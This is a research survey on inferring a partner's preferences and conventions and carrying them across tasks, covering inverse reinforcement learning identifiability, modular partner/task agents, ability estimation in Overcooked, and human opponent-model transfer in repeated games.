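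Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change what a perfect planner does in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability. Watching the agent in other environments might remove the rest, which they call experimental unidentifiability. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like a square *y* that lies on the way. Its behaviour in a second maze can show that it does like *y*, and in a third that it prefers *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away.

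The robot may not need to know which reward explains a person's behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, some predictions about a new environment are the same under every reward that fits the old behaviour. If somebody moves the plates but leaves the tomatoes on the left, the robot can predict that she will go left, whether she likes tomatoes or likes going left.

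### Watching her in a second kitchen

Two environments can determine the reward if they differ in the right way. Suppose that the robot watches the woman in two kitchens and that she wants the same things in both. Each kitchen gives its own version of the formula above, with its own unknown *v*, and both must produce the same reward. Setting them equal gives a system of linear equations with two unknowns for every situation. One unknown always survives, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to that constant exactly when the equations settle everything else. Formally, for each action *a*, write the block

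[ *I* − γ₁*T*¹ₐ  *I* − γ₂*T*²ₐ ]

where *I* is the identity matrix, and *T*¹ₐ and *T*²ₐ hold the probabilities of moving between situations in the two kitchens when she takes action *a*. Stack the blocks for all the actions. The matrix must have rank 2|*S*| − 1, where |*S*| is the number of situations. The rank counts how many of the equations are independent, so a kitchen with 100 situations needs 199. A designer who knows how both kitchens work can check this before anyone starts cooking.

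Observing two people with the same goal but different patience can sometimes be enough to infer the reward behind their behaviour, even in one kitchen. Assuming that the reward depends on only a few features, such as which food a person gets and how far they walk, also helps because it leaves fewer numbers to estimate.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if an environment has a variable that changes regardless of what the expert does, observing her in any number of versions of that environment cannot fully reveal her preferences. For example, if a cook has only used kitchens without a thermostat, her behaviour in them cannot show what temperature she prefers. This matters only once she moves to a kitchen that has one.

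An experimenter who can choose the environments needs only a few to learn how much an agent values each situation. Amin and Singh first let the agent choose between staying in one situation and moving to another. Each environment tests many such pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates for the best situation. The same procedure finds the worst. The agent then chooses between each of the other situations and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find the point at which the agent switches, which gives the situation's value on a scale from worst to best. With *d* situations and a tolerance of ε, the number of environments grows only as log(*d*/ε). For 1,000 situations and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the procedure takes about 27 environments.

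This assumes a perfectly rational agent and an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. Amin and Singh propose that experimenters who can only move walls should pick, at each step, the maze that is sure to rule out the most rewards still considered possible. They tested this on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best analysis of a single maze misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 points. A household robot has much less freedom than either experimenter, but it can move the tomatoes and see where she goes.

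### Why a recovered reward can still fail

The rank condition assumes that the robot knows both policies exactly, but a real robot has only a limited number of observations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the condition holds but the recovered reward still performs very poorly. The example has two situations, say being in a kitchen or a hall, and two actions, say pressing one of two buttons. The expert earns a point for each step she spends in the kitchen and nothing in the hall.

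In the first house, she is in the hall at the next step with probability 0.75, whichever button she presses. In the second house this probability is 0.25, except that pressing the first button while in the hall raises it slightly, say to 0.26. This gives her a slight reason to avoid that button, and under the noisy-rational formula she presses it about 49.8 per cent of the time. Somebody who lost a point for each step in the kitchen would press it about 50.2 per cent of the time. The rank condition holds however small the button's effect, since exact knowledge of the policies would distinguish the two people. In practice, the robot would need tens of thousands of presses to tell them apart, and before then it could easily conclude that she hates the kitchen.

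In a third house, both buttons in the hall lead to the kitchen. In the kitchen, one button keeps her there and the other sends her out, so her preference now matters a great deal. An agent that acted on the reversed reward would tend to leave the kitchen when she would tend to stay. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put its shortfall under her true reward at about 4.81, where zero would mean perfect transfer.

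They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that it cannot detect. The rank condition requires the two sets to have nothing in common except constants, but the sets can meet this requirement and still nearly coincide. The second principal angle between them, θ₂, measures how far apart they are. In plain words, their first theorem says that a reward that nearly explains the expert in two sufficiently different environments will work almost as well as her own in any other environment with the same situations and actions. Formally, if her behaviour in both is within ε̂ of the best possible under the recovered reward, the loss in a new environment is at most

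ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

where η and σ depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the possible loss. A second theorem covers a reward recovered from a single environment, which works approximately in environments close enough to that one. In simulations on a windy grid, with one expert in a north wind and the other in an east wind, stronger winds made the two environments more different and the recovered reward transferred better. But the constants in the guarantee are large, so it promises little unless the robot can explain the observed behaviour almost perfectly.

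In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about learning from a single environment. They prove that even a tiny change in how the environment works, or in the discount factor, can make the recovered reward as wrong as possible. They allow the reward to depend on where an action leads. Suppose that a fridge door sticks 1 time in 100. The robot might infer that the woman gets 99,000 points when it sticks and −1,000 when it opens. These average to zero, so they do not affect her behaviour. If the door of a new fridge sticks 2 times in 100, the average becomes +1,000, and the robot expects her to keep pulling it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this by making rewards depend only on situations and actions, and by limiting the size of the rewards. A robot with reasonable limits on what people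 might want is therefore safer than the worst case suggests, though it has to get those limits from somewhere other than her behaviour.

### Wrong assumptions about how she chooses

All of these results assume that the robot knows how the woman turns her wishes into actions. Skalse and Abate also worked out which mistakes about this are tolerable. If the robot assumes noisy rationality and is wrong only about how noisy she is, it still ranks all policies correctly. If she deviates from that assumption in other ways but still takes the best action most often in every situation, the robot can still find the best policy for her. If it assumes instead that she is perfectly rational, the theorems allow no deviation at all. Under either assumption, a slight mistake about how patient she is, or about how the environment works, can produce a large error in the reward. Many people also behave as if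 they discount hyperbolically rather than by a fixed factor, which makes them especially impatient about the near future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally does not reveal enough to find even the best policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot cannot learn both what the woman wants and how she chooses from her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner that turns the reward into behaviour, and show that any reward fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The woman might be rational and enjoy doing exactly what she does, she might hate all of it and reliably pick the worst option, or she might want nothing and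 follow a fixed routine. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because these accounts are about as simple as a description of her behaviour, while a realistic account of human biases is more complicated. Watching her in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, since moving the tomatoes was informative only because the robot had assumed that she tends to go towards what she likes.

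The consequences depend on what the robot uses the model for. Reversing both her reward and her planner leaves the predicted behaviour the same in every kitchen, so a robot that only needs to keep out of her way could use the reversed model safely. But if it used that model to help her, it would give her exactly what she does not want. The "enjoys doing exactly what she does" account instead fails as soon as she enters an unfamiliar situation.

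Armstrong and Mindermann's own answer is that the robot needs some assumptions that it cannot get from observation. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions. Several groups have tried building in specific ones:

- **Known biases.** *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming rationality can be worse than learning nothing, but that a correct model of someone's irrationality can reveal more than rational behaviour would. A perfectly rational cook always goes to the tomatoes whether she likes them slightly or a lot, while a noisy one makes fewer mistakes the more she likes them.
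- **Limited attention.** *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who overlook parts of a scene. To fit ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to the same behaviour, the experimenters gave it an optional bonus for crossing ice patches. It could then explain inattention as a liking for ice, which would give the wrong prediction once the person noticed the ice.
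- **One reward, changing attention.** *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a robot direct a person's attention to features that the first demonstrations left unclear, and then collect more. It assumes that the person wants the same things throughout but attends to different features each time.
- **Shared tastes.** *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats many agents' preferences as mixtures of a few basic ones and pools their data. This improved the recovered rewards for situations that an agent's own data did not cover, and its predictions held up in a changed version of a simulated recommendation system.

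The last of these is the most practical for a household robot, because it gives the robot a source for its initial guess about the tomatoes, though that guess may still be wrong about an unusual cook. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that the person's policy is fixed. Somebody in a new kitchen often spends the first few days learning where everything is, and a robot could mistake her early wandering for a preference.

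### What cooperative agents gain by replanning

Skalse and Abate's analysis covers an agent acting alone. In a team, each agent's choices are part of the others' environment, and an agent may also have goals that concern the others. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cover such goals, so that an observer can infer, for example, that one agent is helping another to open a box. Other researchers have built agents that use this inference to decide what to do.

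*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps its own beliefs separate from its estimate of another agent's beliefs. Active inference is a theory of behaviour in which agents choose actions both to get what they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. The agent plans by alternating between the other agent's likely actions and its own possible replies. In one task, two agents had to swap corners of a three-by-three grid. Agents without theory of mind both headed through the middle square, collided and stayed stuck, whereas an agent with theory of mind predicted the other's route and went round. In the second task, both agents knew where one apple was, and the agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other agent and found another elsewhere.

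Pitliya and colleagues describe their method as generalisable, and the same planning procedure worked in both tasks. But they wrote a separate model of the world for each task and told the agent what its partner wanted, so it had nothing to learn about its partner in one task that it could use in the other. They report illustrative runs without aggregate statistics. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents.

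Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, tested a simpler agent with people in a cooking game much like Overcooked. The agent splits soup-making into jobs such as fetching, chopping and serving, and chooses among them by a noisy-rational rule that weighs the value of each job against the distance to it. It then infers from its partner's last move, using Bayes' rule, which job the partner is heading for. If both are heading for the same job and the partner is closer, the agent picks another.

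Each of the 111 participants played five maps. Some played with this agent, some with a version that ignored their intentions, and some with each other. Teams of a person and an agent scored about 122 points more when the agent had theory of mind (95 per cent interval 70 to 174), where a dish served immediately was worth 150. The advantage was largest on maps where the jobs were far apart, because a wasted trip took more time. The agent needed no training on any map because it could replan from the floor plan, but it could not discover new strategies, such as passing ingredients over a counter, as some pairs of people did.

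The tests changed the layout, and on one map the recipe too, so they show that this way of planning works in several kitchens. They do not test whether knowledge of a particular partner carries over, because the agent began each inference by assuming that every job was equally likely and kept no record of the person from one move to the next. Each person played all five maps with the same kind of agent, so an agent that kept such a record could have noticed on the first map that someone always liked to chop and used this on the second.

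## Separating the partner from the task

One way to make a partner model reusable is to split what the agent has learned into a part about the partner and a part about the task. The agent then replaces only the task part when the task changes and only the partner part when a new partner arrives. Deciding what belongs in each part is difficult because the agent always sees the partner and the task together.

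### Traits behind a player's choices

An early version of this split comes from video games. Shahine and Banerjee (2007), in *Player Modeling using Knowledge transfer*, wanted a computer-controlled character to learn about a human player in one game and use the knowledge in another. They started from a 1999 method by Suryadi and Gmytrasiewicz, which assumes that the player gives every available action a score, or utility, and picks the highest. The utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome:

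*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is the value of a feature, and each weight *w* is how much the player cares about that feature. The character predicts the player's next action and, whenever the prediction is wrong, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

In the first game, anti-air defence, two players each choose one of two incoming missiles to shoot down, without communicating. If both choose the same missile, the other gets through. The features are the damage a missile would do and the cost of intercepting it. In the second game, predator-prey, the two players chase a prey around a grid and try to trap it from opposite sides. The features are the player's distance from the prey and a score for how well the two players have spread out around it. Weights on damage and cost are useless in this game because it has neither, so the character would have to be learned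 again, even for the same player.

Shahine and Banerjee therefore built each weight out of traits that they assumed to be constant across games, such as team spirit or attitude to risk:

*w*ₖ = Σ *p*ⱼ *f*ⱼₖ

Here *p*ⱼ is the strength of trait *j* in this player. The factor *f*ⱼₖ is 1 if the trait makes a player want more of feature *k*, −1 if it makes them want less, and 0 if it has no effect. The designer fills in these factors from the meaning of each game, so the character has to learn only the trait strengths. For example, a team spirit of strength 0.9 lowers the weight on damage by 0.9 in the first game and raises the weight on spread by 0.9 in the second.

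A single game may not reveal all the traits. If a trait affects none of the game's features, its strength stays unknown. If two traits affect every feature in the same way, the character can learn only their sum. It cannot tell a player with strengths of 0.8 and 0.1 from one with 0.1 and 0.8, so it may predict badly in a later game where the two traits affect the features differently.

To test the method, they simulated a player with three unnamed traits, with strengths of 0.95, 0.272 and 0.13. After 1,000 rounds of anti-air defence, the character estimated the first at 0.98 and the third at 0.18. The second had no effect in that game, so its estimate stayed at zero. The character then moved to predator-prey, where all three traits matter, and made fewer wrong predictions than a character that started from scratch. Its error was lower at the beginning and at the end.

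This evidence is thin. The results average only three runs, and the measure was a running average of all errors so far, so a good start also lowers the later figures. The experiment did not test the traits of a different player for comparison, so some of the benefit may come from facts about any sensible hunter, such as wanting to be near the prey. Since the simulated player had constant traits by design, the experiment also could not show whether people's traits are constant.

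### Predicting real people in a second task

A simpler version of the idea uses features that both tasks share, so the weights carry over directly. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, tried this with 19 students. Each student built a six-step practice model and a 17-step model aeroplane, in any order they liked. The features covered whether a step used the same part or tool as the last one, and whether the student did the physically or mentally demanding steps early or late.

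The program used inverse reinforcement learning to learn each student's weights from the practice model, and then correctly predicted 86.6 per cent of the students' steps on the aeroplane. Picking at random among the possible next steps would have scored 54.3 per cent, and a planner with random weights on the same features scored 82.8 per cent. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over guessing therefore came from information about the task and the features, and the rest came from the weights learned for each student.

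Some of the mistakes show why a preference can fail to carry over. One student's last three practice steps happened to be the more mentally demanding ones, and the program mistook this for a preference. Another student left part of the propellers until last, apparently for fear of breaking them, but nothing in the practice model was that fragile.

A follow-up by Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023), *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, had a robot fetch the parts and let it correct its weights during the aeroplane task. With 18 people, the accuracy was:

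| Starting weights | Corrected during the new task? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the practice task | Yes | 81.8% |
| Random | Yes | 79.2% |
| From the practice task | No | 76.9% |

When the robot could also learn during the task, having watched the person earlier raised its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A further test with ten people left out a feature many of them cared about, which was whether they could keep working on the same part. Letting them point out the missing feature raised accuracy from 71 to 84 per cent.

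The choice of first task also affects what a robot can learn about its partner. *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences* by Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) gives the example of a robot learning how a traveller trades time against money. The robot can't learn this from a map with only one route. A good first map only has to distinguish travellers who would take different routes on the second map. For some second tasks, a shorter first task is enough.

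In all of these experiments the designers chose the features by hand. *PsiPhi-Learning* (2021) learns them from recordings of other agents whose tasks are unknown. It fits one set of features for all agents and a separate set of preferences for each. The learning agent then uses these to choose its own actions rather than to predict what the same agents would do in a new task.

### Conventions as tie-breakers

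Knowing what a partner wants is not enough to predict which end of the counter she will use for the onions if both are equally good. Shih and colleagues designed their separation of partner and task for this case. Their tasks differ only in the reward, and the partner-specific part of their model consists of her conventions.

For each situation *s*, they first ask how good each of the partner's actions would be if the ego agent gave its best reply:

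*Q*ₛ(*a*ₚ) = max over *a*ₑ of *Q*(*s*, *a*ₑ, *a*ₚ)

Here *a*ₚ is the partner's action, *a*ₑ is the ego agent's, and *Q* is the total reward the pair can expect from that combination if both play well afterwards. These values depend on the task alone. The partner's convention ρ is a function that turns them into an action:

*a*ₚ = ρ(*s*, *Q*ₛ)

In the two-button game, left and right are each worth 1 to the partner, and a partner with the convention "left" presses left. If matching on the left stops earning anything, the values change from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and any sensible partner presses right. A task can therefore determine what every sensible partner does, and each of those partners will act differently in some other task.

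So if a situation has the same values in two tasks, the partner will act the same way there in both. The theory guarantees nothing about situations with new values. Shih and colleagues assume that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about her choices in others.

### Multiplying two modules

The agent itself consists of several small neural networks. It has one task module for each task and one partner module for each partner. The task module takes in the situation *s* and produces a probability for each action, *g*ᵗ(*a* | *s*), together with a list of numbers *z* that describes the situation. The partner module for partner *i* takes in only *z* and produces a second set of probabilities, *g*ᵖᵢ(*a* | *z*). The agent multiplies the two:

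πᵢ(*a* | *s*) = *g*ᵗ(*a* | *s*) × *g*ᵖᵢ(*a* | *z*) / *Z*ᵢ

Dividing by *Z*ᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are four possible actions, and the task module gives 0.5 to the second, 0.5 to the fourth and 0 to the others. The partner module gives 0.7 to the second and 0.1 to each of the rest. The products are 0, 0.35, 0 and 0.05, so the agent takes the second action 87.5 per cent of the time and the fourth 12.5 per cent. The partner module changes how often the agent takes each of the two actions that the task module rated equally, but it cannot make the agent take an action to which the task module gave a probability of 0.

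The partner module holds the ego agent's adjustment to its partner, not a prediction of what the partner will do. The distinction matters little in a game where both players must choose the same thing, but it matters in a kitchen, where an agent whose partner is chopping should usually do something else.

Multiplying the modules' outputs does not by itself separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the partner. If the task module doubles the weight of one action and every partner module halves it, the product does not change. The task module might also give every action equal weight, so that each partner module has to learn the whole game. The agent would still play the old task well, but its partner modules would contain information about the old reward.

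Shih and colleagues prevent this with a penalty:

*D*(*s*) = Σₐ | *g*ᵗ(*a* | *s*) − (1/*n*) Σᵢ πᵢ(*a* | *s*) |

The second term is the average of the agent's policies over its *n* training partners. The penalty is zero when the task module gives each action the same probability as this average does. If only one action works, the agent learns to take it with everyone, so the task module must give it a high probability too. If half the partners have settled on the second action and half on the fourth, the task module must give each action a probability of 0.5, and the partner modules must determine which one the agent takes. During training, the agent minimises its usual reinforcement-learning loss plus λ times the average penalty. The experiments used λ from 0 to 0.5.

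A lemma shows why the average best response is worth storing. If the ego agent's best response to any partner action is always a single action, the average is a sufficient statistic for the distribution of best responses across partners, meaning that it keeps all the information about that distribution. This holds because, when every partner calls for exactly one action, the chance that a new partner calls for action *a* is the average probability of *a* across partners.

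Without the condition, an average of 0.5 on each of two actions could mean either that half the partners always need the second action and half always need the fourth, or that every partner needs each of the two with equal probability. The lemma also covers only one situation at a time. Averaging loses any tendency for partners who choose left in one situation to choose left in the next, which is harmless only if choices in different situations are independent.

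### One changed context and one unchanged context

The clearest example is a contextual bandit, a game that here has two contexts and four arms, like levers on a slot machine. Both players see the context and each pulls one arm. They score a point if they pull the same good arm. In the first task, the only good arm in context A is arm 1. Context B has two good arms, 2 and 4, and the players have settled on arm 2. In the second task, the good arm in context A changes, say to arm 3, and context B stays the same.

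Suppose the agent has learned the first task with an even number of partners, so it has one task module and a partner module for each of them. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It freezes all the partner modules, so that they cannot change.
2. It practises the second task with half of the partners and adjusts only the task module.
3. It plays the second task with the other half, using their frozen modules and no further practice.

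In context A, practice shifts the task module from arm 1 to arm 3, which is right for every partner. In context B, the old output still earns the reward with the partners in the practice half, so practice creates no pressure to change the task module's probabilities or its description *z*. When the agent meets one of the remaining partners, her module receives the same *z* and breaks the tie as before, so the agent pulls arm 4 if she had settled on arm 4.

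By then the agent has practised the new task and met the partner, but it has never done that task with that partner. This is one of the few tests that pair a familiar partner with a new task.

The example would turn out differently if arms 3 and 4 both became good in context A. Every partner presumably has some way of choosing between them, but nothing this partner did in the first task reveals hers, and her frozen module was never trained on such a tie.

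### Whether people keep their conventions

The method depends on partners acting the same way wherever the values have not changed. Shih and colleagues checked this with 23 pairs of people playing the bandit game from separate rooms. After each try, the players saw each other's choice but could not otherwise communicate. They had five tries at each of three practice contexts and then moved straight on to three test contexts. The individual results give these numbers of pairs that matched on a good arm at the first try:

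| Context | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A: one good arm, which moved in the test | 22 | 21 |
| B: two good arms, replaced by a different two in the test | 9 | 11 |
| C: two good arms, the same two in the test | 13 | 22 |

If partners chose randomly between two good arms, about 11.5 of 23 pairs would match. In test context B, pairs who had already played 15 rounds together did no better than that. Nearly all pairs matched in context C, where 22 had agreed on an arm by the end of practice, and both partners in 21 of those pairs pulled it again on the first try of the test.

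People therefore kept a convention where nothing had changed, at least for a few minutes. This was an easy case of transfer, since the players only had to repeat in context C what they had just practised. A new tie is harder, and familiarity gave no visible advantage there on the first try.

The same results also cast doubt on the assumption that choices in different situations are independent. By the fifth try, 22 of the pairs had agreed on a good arm in practice contexts B and C and in test context B. Sixteen of these pairs had settled on the lower-numbered good arm in practice context B. All 16 had done the same in practice context C, and 13 did so again with the two new arms in the test. The other six pairs had settled on the higher-numbered arm in practice context B, and all six did so again with the new arms. Many pairs seem to have had something like a general habit of choosing the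 lower-numbered or the higher-numbered arm. The habit emerged only over several tries, but an agent that noticed it could have guessed better than chance which arm each pair would settle on, while an agent that treats every situation separately could not.

### What the agents carried over

In the tests with artificial agents, the bandit had four contexts and eight arms. The new task moved the good arm in contexts that had only one, and left ties between equally good arms unchanged. The partners were simple programs that picked one of the tied arms and stuck to it.

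A second game adds signalling. Two players must copy a goal pattern of one red and one blue block onto a two-by-two grid. They alternate for six turns and earn 10 points for each correctly placed block. Only the red player, the ego agent, can see the goal, so it must use its first move to tell its partner where the blue block belongs. An article by the same researchers for the Stanford AI Lab describes one possible code, in which the red player first puts its block horizontally opposite the blue block's target. The blue player then knows where to go, and the red player uses its remaining turns to move its own block into place. In the new task, the red block belongs on one of the goal pattern's empty cells. The blue player's job is unchanged, so the old code still works.

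In both games, the agent with the penalty scored higher on the new combination of task and partner than a similar modular agent without it. So having two modules is not enough, and it helps to control what goes into each. But both agents used the right partner's module, and Shih and colleagues did not test a different partner's module, so the comparison does not show how much of the score came from knowing the partner.

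The split also helped the agent adapt to a new partner in an old task. The agent keeps its task module, adds a new partner module and trains both. With the penalty, it generally adapted faster than the alternatives in the bandit, the block game and a small version of Hanabi with one colour and two cards per hand. It also did so in the bandit with partners modelled on the human players.

The new-task tests were easier than a change of kitchen would be. The programmers made the scripted partners keep their conventions, so the tests show only that the agent can exploit a convention that lasts. The only evidence that conventions do last comes from the 23 pairs. The agent also always knew which task it was doing and with whom. That assumption is reasonable for a household robot that can recognise its owner, but not for one that joins strangers.

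The restriction to new rewards is more serious. Each round of the bandit is independent, so a change in context A cannot affect context B. In a longer task, the value of an action includes the rewards that come later. If soup with tomatoes starts to earn more, the value of walking to the fridge changes too, even though the walk itself is the same. A change in rewards may therefore leave few situations with exactly the values they had, and the guarantee that the partner will act as before applies only to those situations.

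Hanabi would have been a good test of this, but Shih and colleagues left it out of the new-task experiments because they could not easily write a variety of scripted Hanabi players or alter the game while preserving its ties. These obstacles are practical, but they also suggest that rules and conventions are hard to separate in a game where the meaning of a hint depends on the cards, the remaining tokens and earlier play.

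### Recognising the task and the partner

Later work has removed some of these aids. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) points out that early research on ad hoc teamwork told the agent both what the team was doing and how its members behaved, so the agent only had to plan its own role. It follows an earlier division of the problem into identifying the task, identifying the teammates and then planning. Its own agent sees only part of its surroundings and cannot observe its teammates' actions. *RecBayes* pursues a similar aim in larger environments, without this privileged information even during training. Such methods can replace the labels that Shih's agent received, but recognizing a familiar team is not enough to predict how it will behave in a task it has never done.

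*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, by Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), is the closest later attempt to answer that question. They found that researchers had given "little attention, if any" to partner models that carry over across many tasks with the same individual. They represent the partner separately from the task, as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as whether she can carry a plate or chop, and assume that these stay the same from task to task. An action that needs a missing ability has no effect.

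After each task, their agent works out the list by trial and error:

1. It draws 500 possible lists at random.
2. For each list, it plans how a team with those abilities would have done the task.
3. It keeps the lists whose plans came close to what actually happened.
4. It credits the partner with each ability that appears in more than half of the lists it has kept so far.

It then plans the next task for both of them on that basis, but carries out only its own share. It needs no training with other partners, and the new task can have a different layout and goal.

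After five tidying tasks in a simulated flat, the agent had correctly worked out whether its partner had each of almost all 20 possible abilities. At first the partner had to correct about 75 per cent of the agent's actions. That share fell below 5 per cent with a partner who could handle objects in only two rooms, and below 30 per cent with a more able one.

Overcooked was a harder test, with nine tasks that combined three layouts with three recipes. The agent learned from five tasks and planned for the other four. After the five tasks, it was wrong about 18 to 20 per cent of its partner's ten abilities. In the four held-out tasks, its plans contained more workable actions than those of an agent that assumed its partner could do everything, so the partner model did transfer. Yet during the learning tasks, two of the three kinds of partner had to correct the agent about as often as before.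 It had learned not to ask for actions its partner could not do, but there were many equally good ways to make a dish, and it still could not tell which one its partner would choose, which is the gap that conventions fill in the bandit game.

Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people, who each played 15 games in which the software blocked some of their actions. The original method compares each list with a single plan. People rarely followed that plan, so the agent kept fewer than ten lists and got 46 to 75 per cent of the abilities wrong. A second version compares each list with up to 50 plans and keeps it if any plan fits. This reduced the errors to 29, 39 and 27 per cent for the three kinds of restriction.

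That is a large improvement, but the agent still knew little about these players. Those who could not handle any of the three vegetables lacked three of the ten abilities. An agent that assumed they had every ability would have been wrong on 30 per cent of the list, and the improved method was wrong on 29 per cent. For players who could not handle either plate or deliver a dish, the same assumption would have been wrong on 30 per cent and the improved method was wrong on 27 per cent. As in the earlier work, the software imposed the same restriction in every task, which guaranteed that what the agent was trying to learn would carry over.

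The agent also needs to know the goal of each task in advance. It assumes that its partner knows what both of them can do and corrects the agent when it is wrong. Tisnikar and colleagues propose inferring preferences alongside abilities, so that the agent could distinguish a partner who cannot chop onions from one who prefers not to.

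## How people carry what they learned about a player into a new game

People often learn about someone in one setting and use that knowledge in another, as Tisnikar and colleagues wanted their agent to do. To study this, psychologists have people play one game repeatedly against a player and then a different game against the same player. The early rounds of the second game matter most, because people who score well twenty rounds in may only have learned the new game from scratch. A good score in the first few rounds suggests that they brought something with them, which could be knowledge of the player or a useful habit of their own.

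### Levels of reasoning in rock-paper-scissors

Guennouni and Speekenbrink (2022), in *Transfer of learned opponent models in repeated games*, had people play three games in a row against computer programs. In each game, one side's gain was the other's loss, so people could use what they learned only to beat their opponent.

The programs used a limited amount of "I think that you think" reasoning, which researchers sort into levels. A level-0 player doesn't consider the other side at all, and in this experiment that meant repeating its last move. A level-1 player assumes that it faces a level-0 player and plays whatever beats that. A level-2 player assumes that it faces a level-1 player. Suppose that a person and a program have both just played rock:

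| Program | Move it expects from the person | Its own move | Person's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Rock again | Paper | Scissors |
| Level 2 | Paper, to beat a repeated rock | Scissors | Rock |

The second game, Fire-Water-Grass, has the same structure with new names: water beats fire, grass beats water and fire beats grass. Having learned only to play scissors after rock doesn't help here, but someone who has learned that the program plays whatever beats their last move can work out a winning move straight away.

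In the first experiment, 52 people each played against one program, at level 1 or level 2, for 50 rounds of each game. In the third game, Numbers, both sides pick a number from 1 to 5, and a player wins by picking exactly one more than the other, with 1 beating 5. A win scored 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The programs moved at random 10 per cent of the time, so a player who predicted them perfectly would have averaged about 0.9 a round. Random play would have averaged 0. People averaged 0.29 in rock-paper-scissors, 0.45 in Fire-Water-Grass and 0.31 in Numbers.

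In the second experiment, 50 people faced both programs in every game, one after the other, and could look back at earlier rounds. The third game was now a penalty shootout, in which the person shoots left, right or centre and scores if the goalkeeper goes elsewhere. A random shooter scores two times in three, so the researchers adjusted the results to make random play worth 0. The table gives the average score per round in rounds 2 to 6, leaving out the first round because the program had no previous move to reason from:

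| Game | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, first opponent | Experiment 2, second opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Fire-Water-Grass | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Numbers | 0.15 | – | – |
| Shootout | – | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Only the scores of 0.06 and 0.07, from people who had not yet played anything, were statistically indistinguishable from zero. People therefore carried something over. But the 0.14 came from people meeting their second opponent for the first time, so at least part of the benefit may not depend on knowing the opponent. Everyone also played the games in the same order, so it is hard to rule out general practice as an explanation. Guennouni and Speekenbrink reply that practice should also have raised early scores between the first and second opponent within each game, and they found no reliable rise.

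The opponent's sophistication had mixed effects. In the first experiment, people did better overall against the level-1 program, but there was no evidence from the early rounds that they carried over more of what they had learned about it. In the second, they did better against level 2 in rock-paper-scissors but against level 1 in the shootout, where there was also some evidence that transfer was easier against level 1.

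### Reasoning first, habit later

Guennouni and Speekenbrink compared several models of how people chose their moves. One is a Bayesian reasoner that starts by treating levels 0, 1 and 2 as equally likely and updates after every move:

P(level *k* | moves) ∝ P(level *k*) × Π [θ/*n* + (1 − θ) *f*ₖ]

The product runs over the opponent's moves so far, *n* is the number of possible moves, θ is the chance that the opponent moves at random, and *f*ₖ is 1 if a level-*k* player would have made that move and 0 otherwise. If θ is 0.1 and there are three possible moves, a move that fits level 1 but not level 2 multiplies the odds of level 1 over level 2 by 28, so a few such moves strongly favour level 1. The reasoner can start the next game with the beliefs it held at the end of the last one.

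The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely when they have led to rewards. It keeps a separate value for every move after every combination of previous moves, which is 27 values in rock-paper-scissors and 125 in Numbers. It has to learn them all again in a new game.

Over the whole experiment, reinforcement learning fitted more people than any other model, and the Bayesian reasoner fitted few. But in the early rounds of later games, the Bayesian reasoner that kept its beliefs between games usually predicted people's moves best, and reinforcement learning overtook it later, except in the first stage of the shootout, where reinforcement learning was ahead from the start. A model that let people switch between strategies fitted both experiments better than one that did not, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Guennouni and Speekenbrink had not predicted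 this switching. They suggest that people reason about an opponent when they have no other basis for choosing a move, and stop making the effort once habit works as well.

People might also have won by following a simple rule, which is to copy the program's last move after beating it. This works because both programs make the same move whenever the person has just won. If the person's rock has beaten the program's scissors, both programs play paper next, and scissors beats paper. Anyone who wins once can therefore keep beating either program, apart from its occasional random moves. The rule also works in Fire-Water-Grass and in the shootout. In Numbers, copying only ties, but going two steps up from one's own last number wins. In rock-paper-scissors, this second rule picks the same move as copying does after a win.

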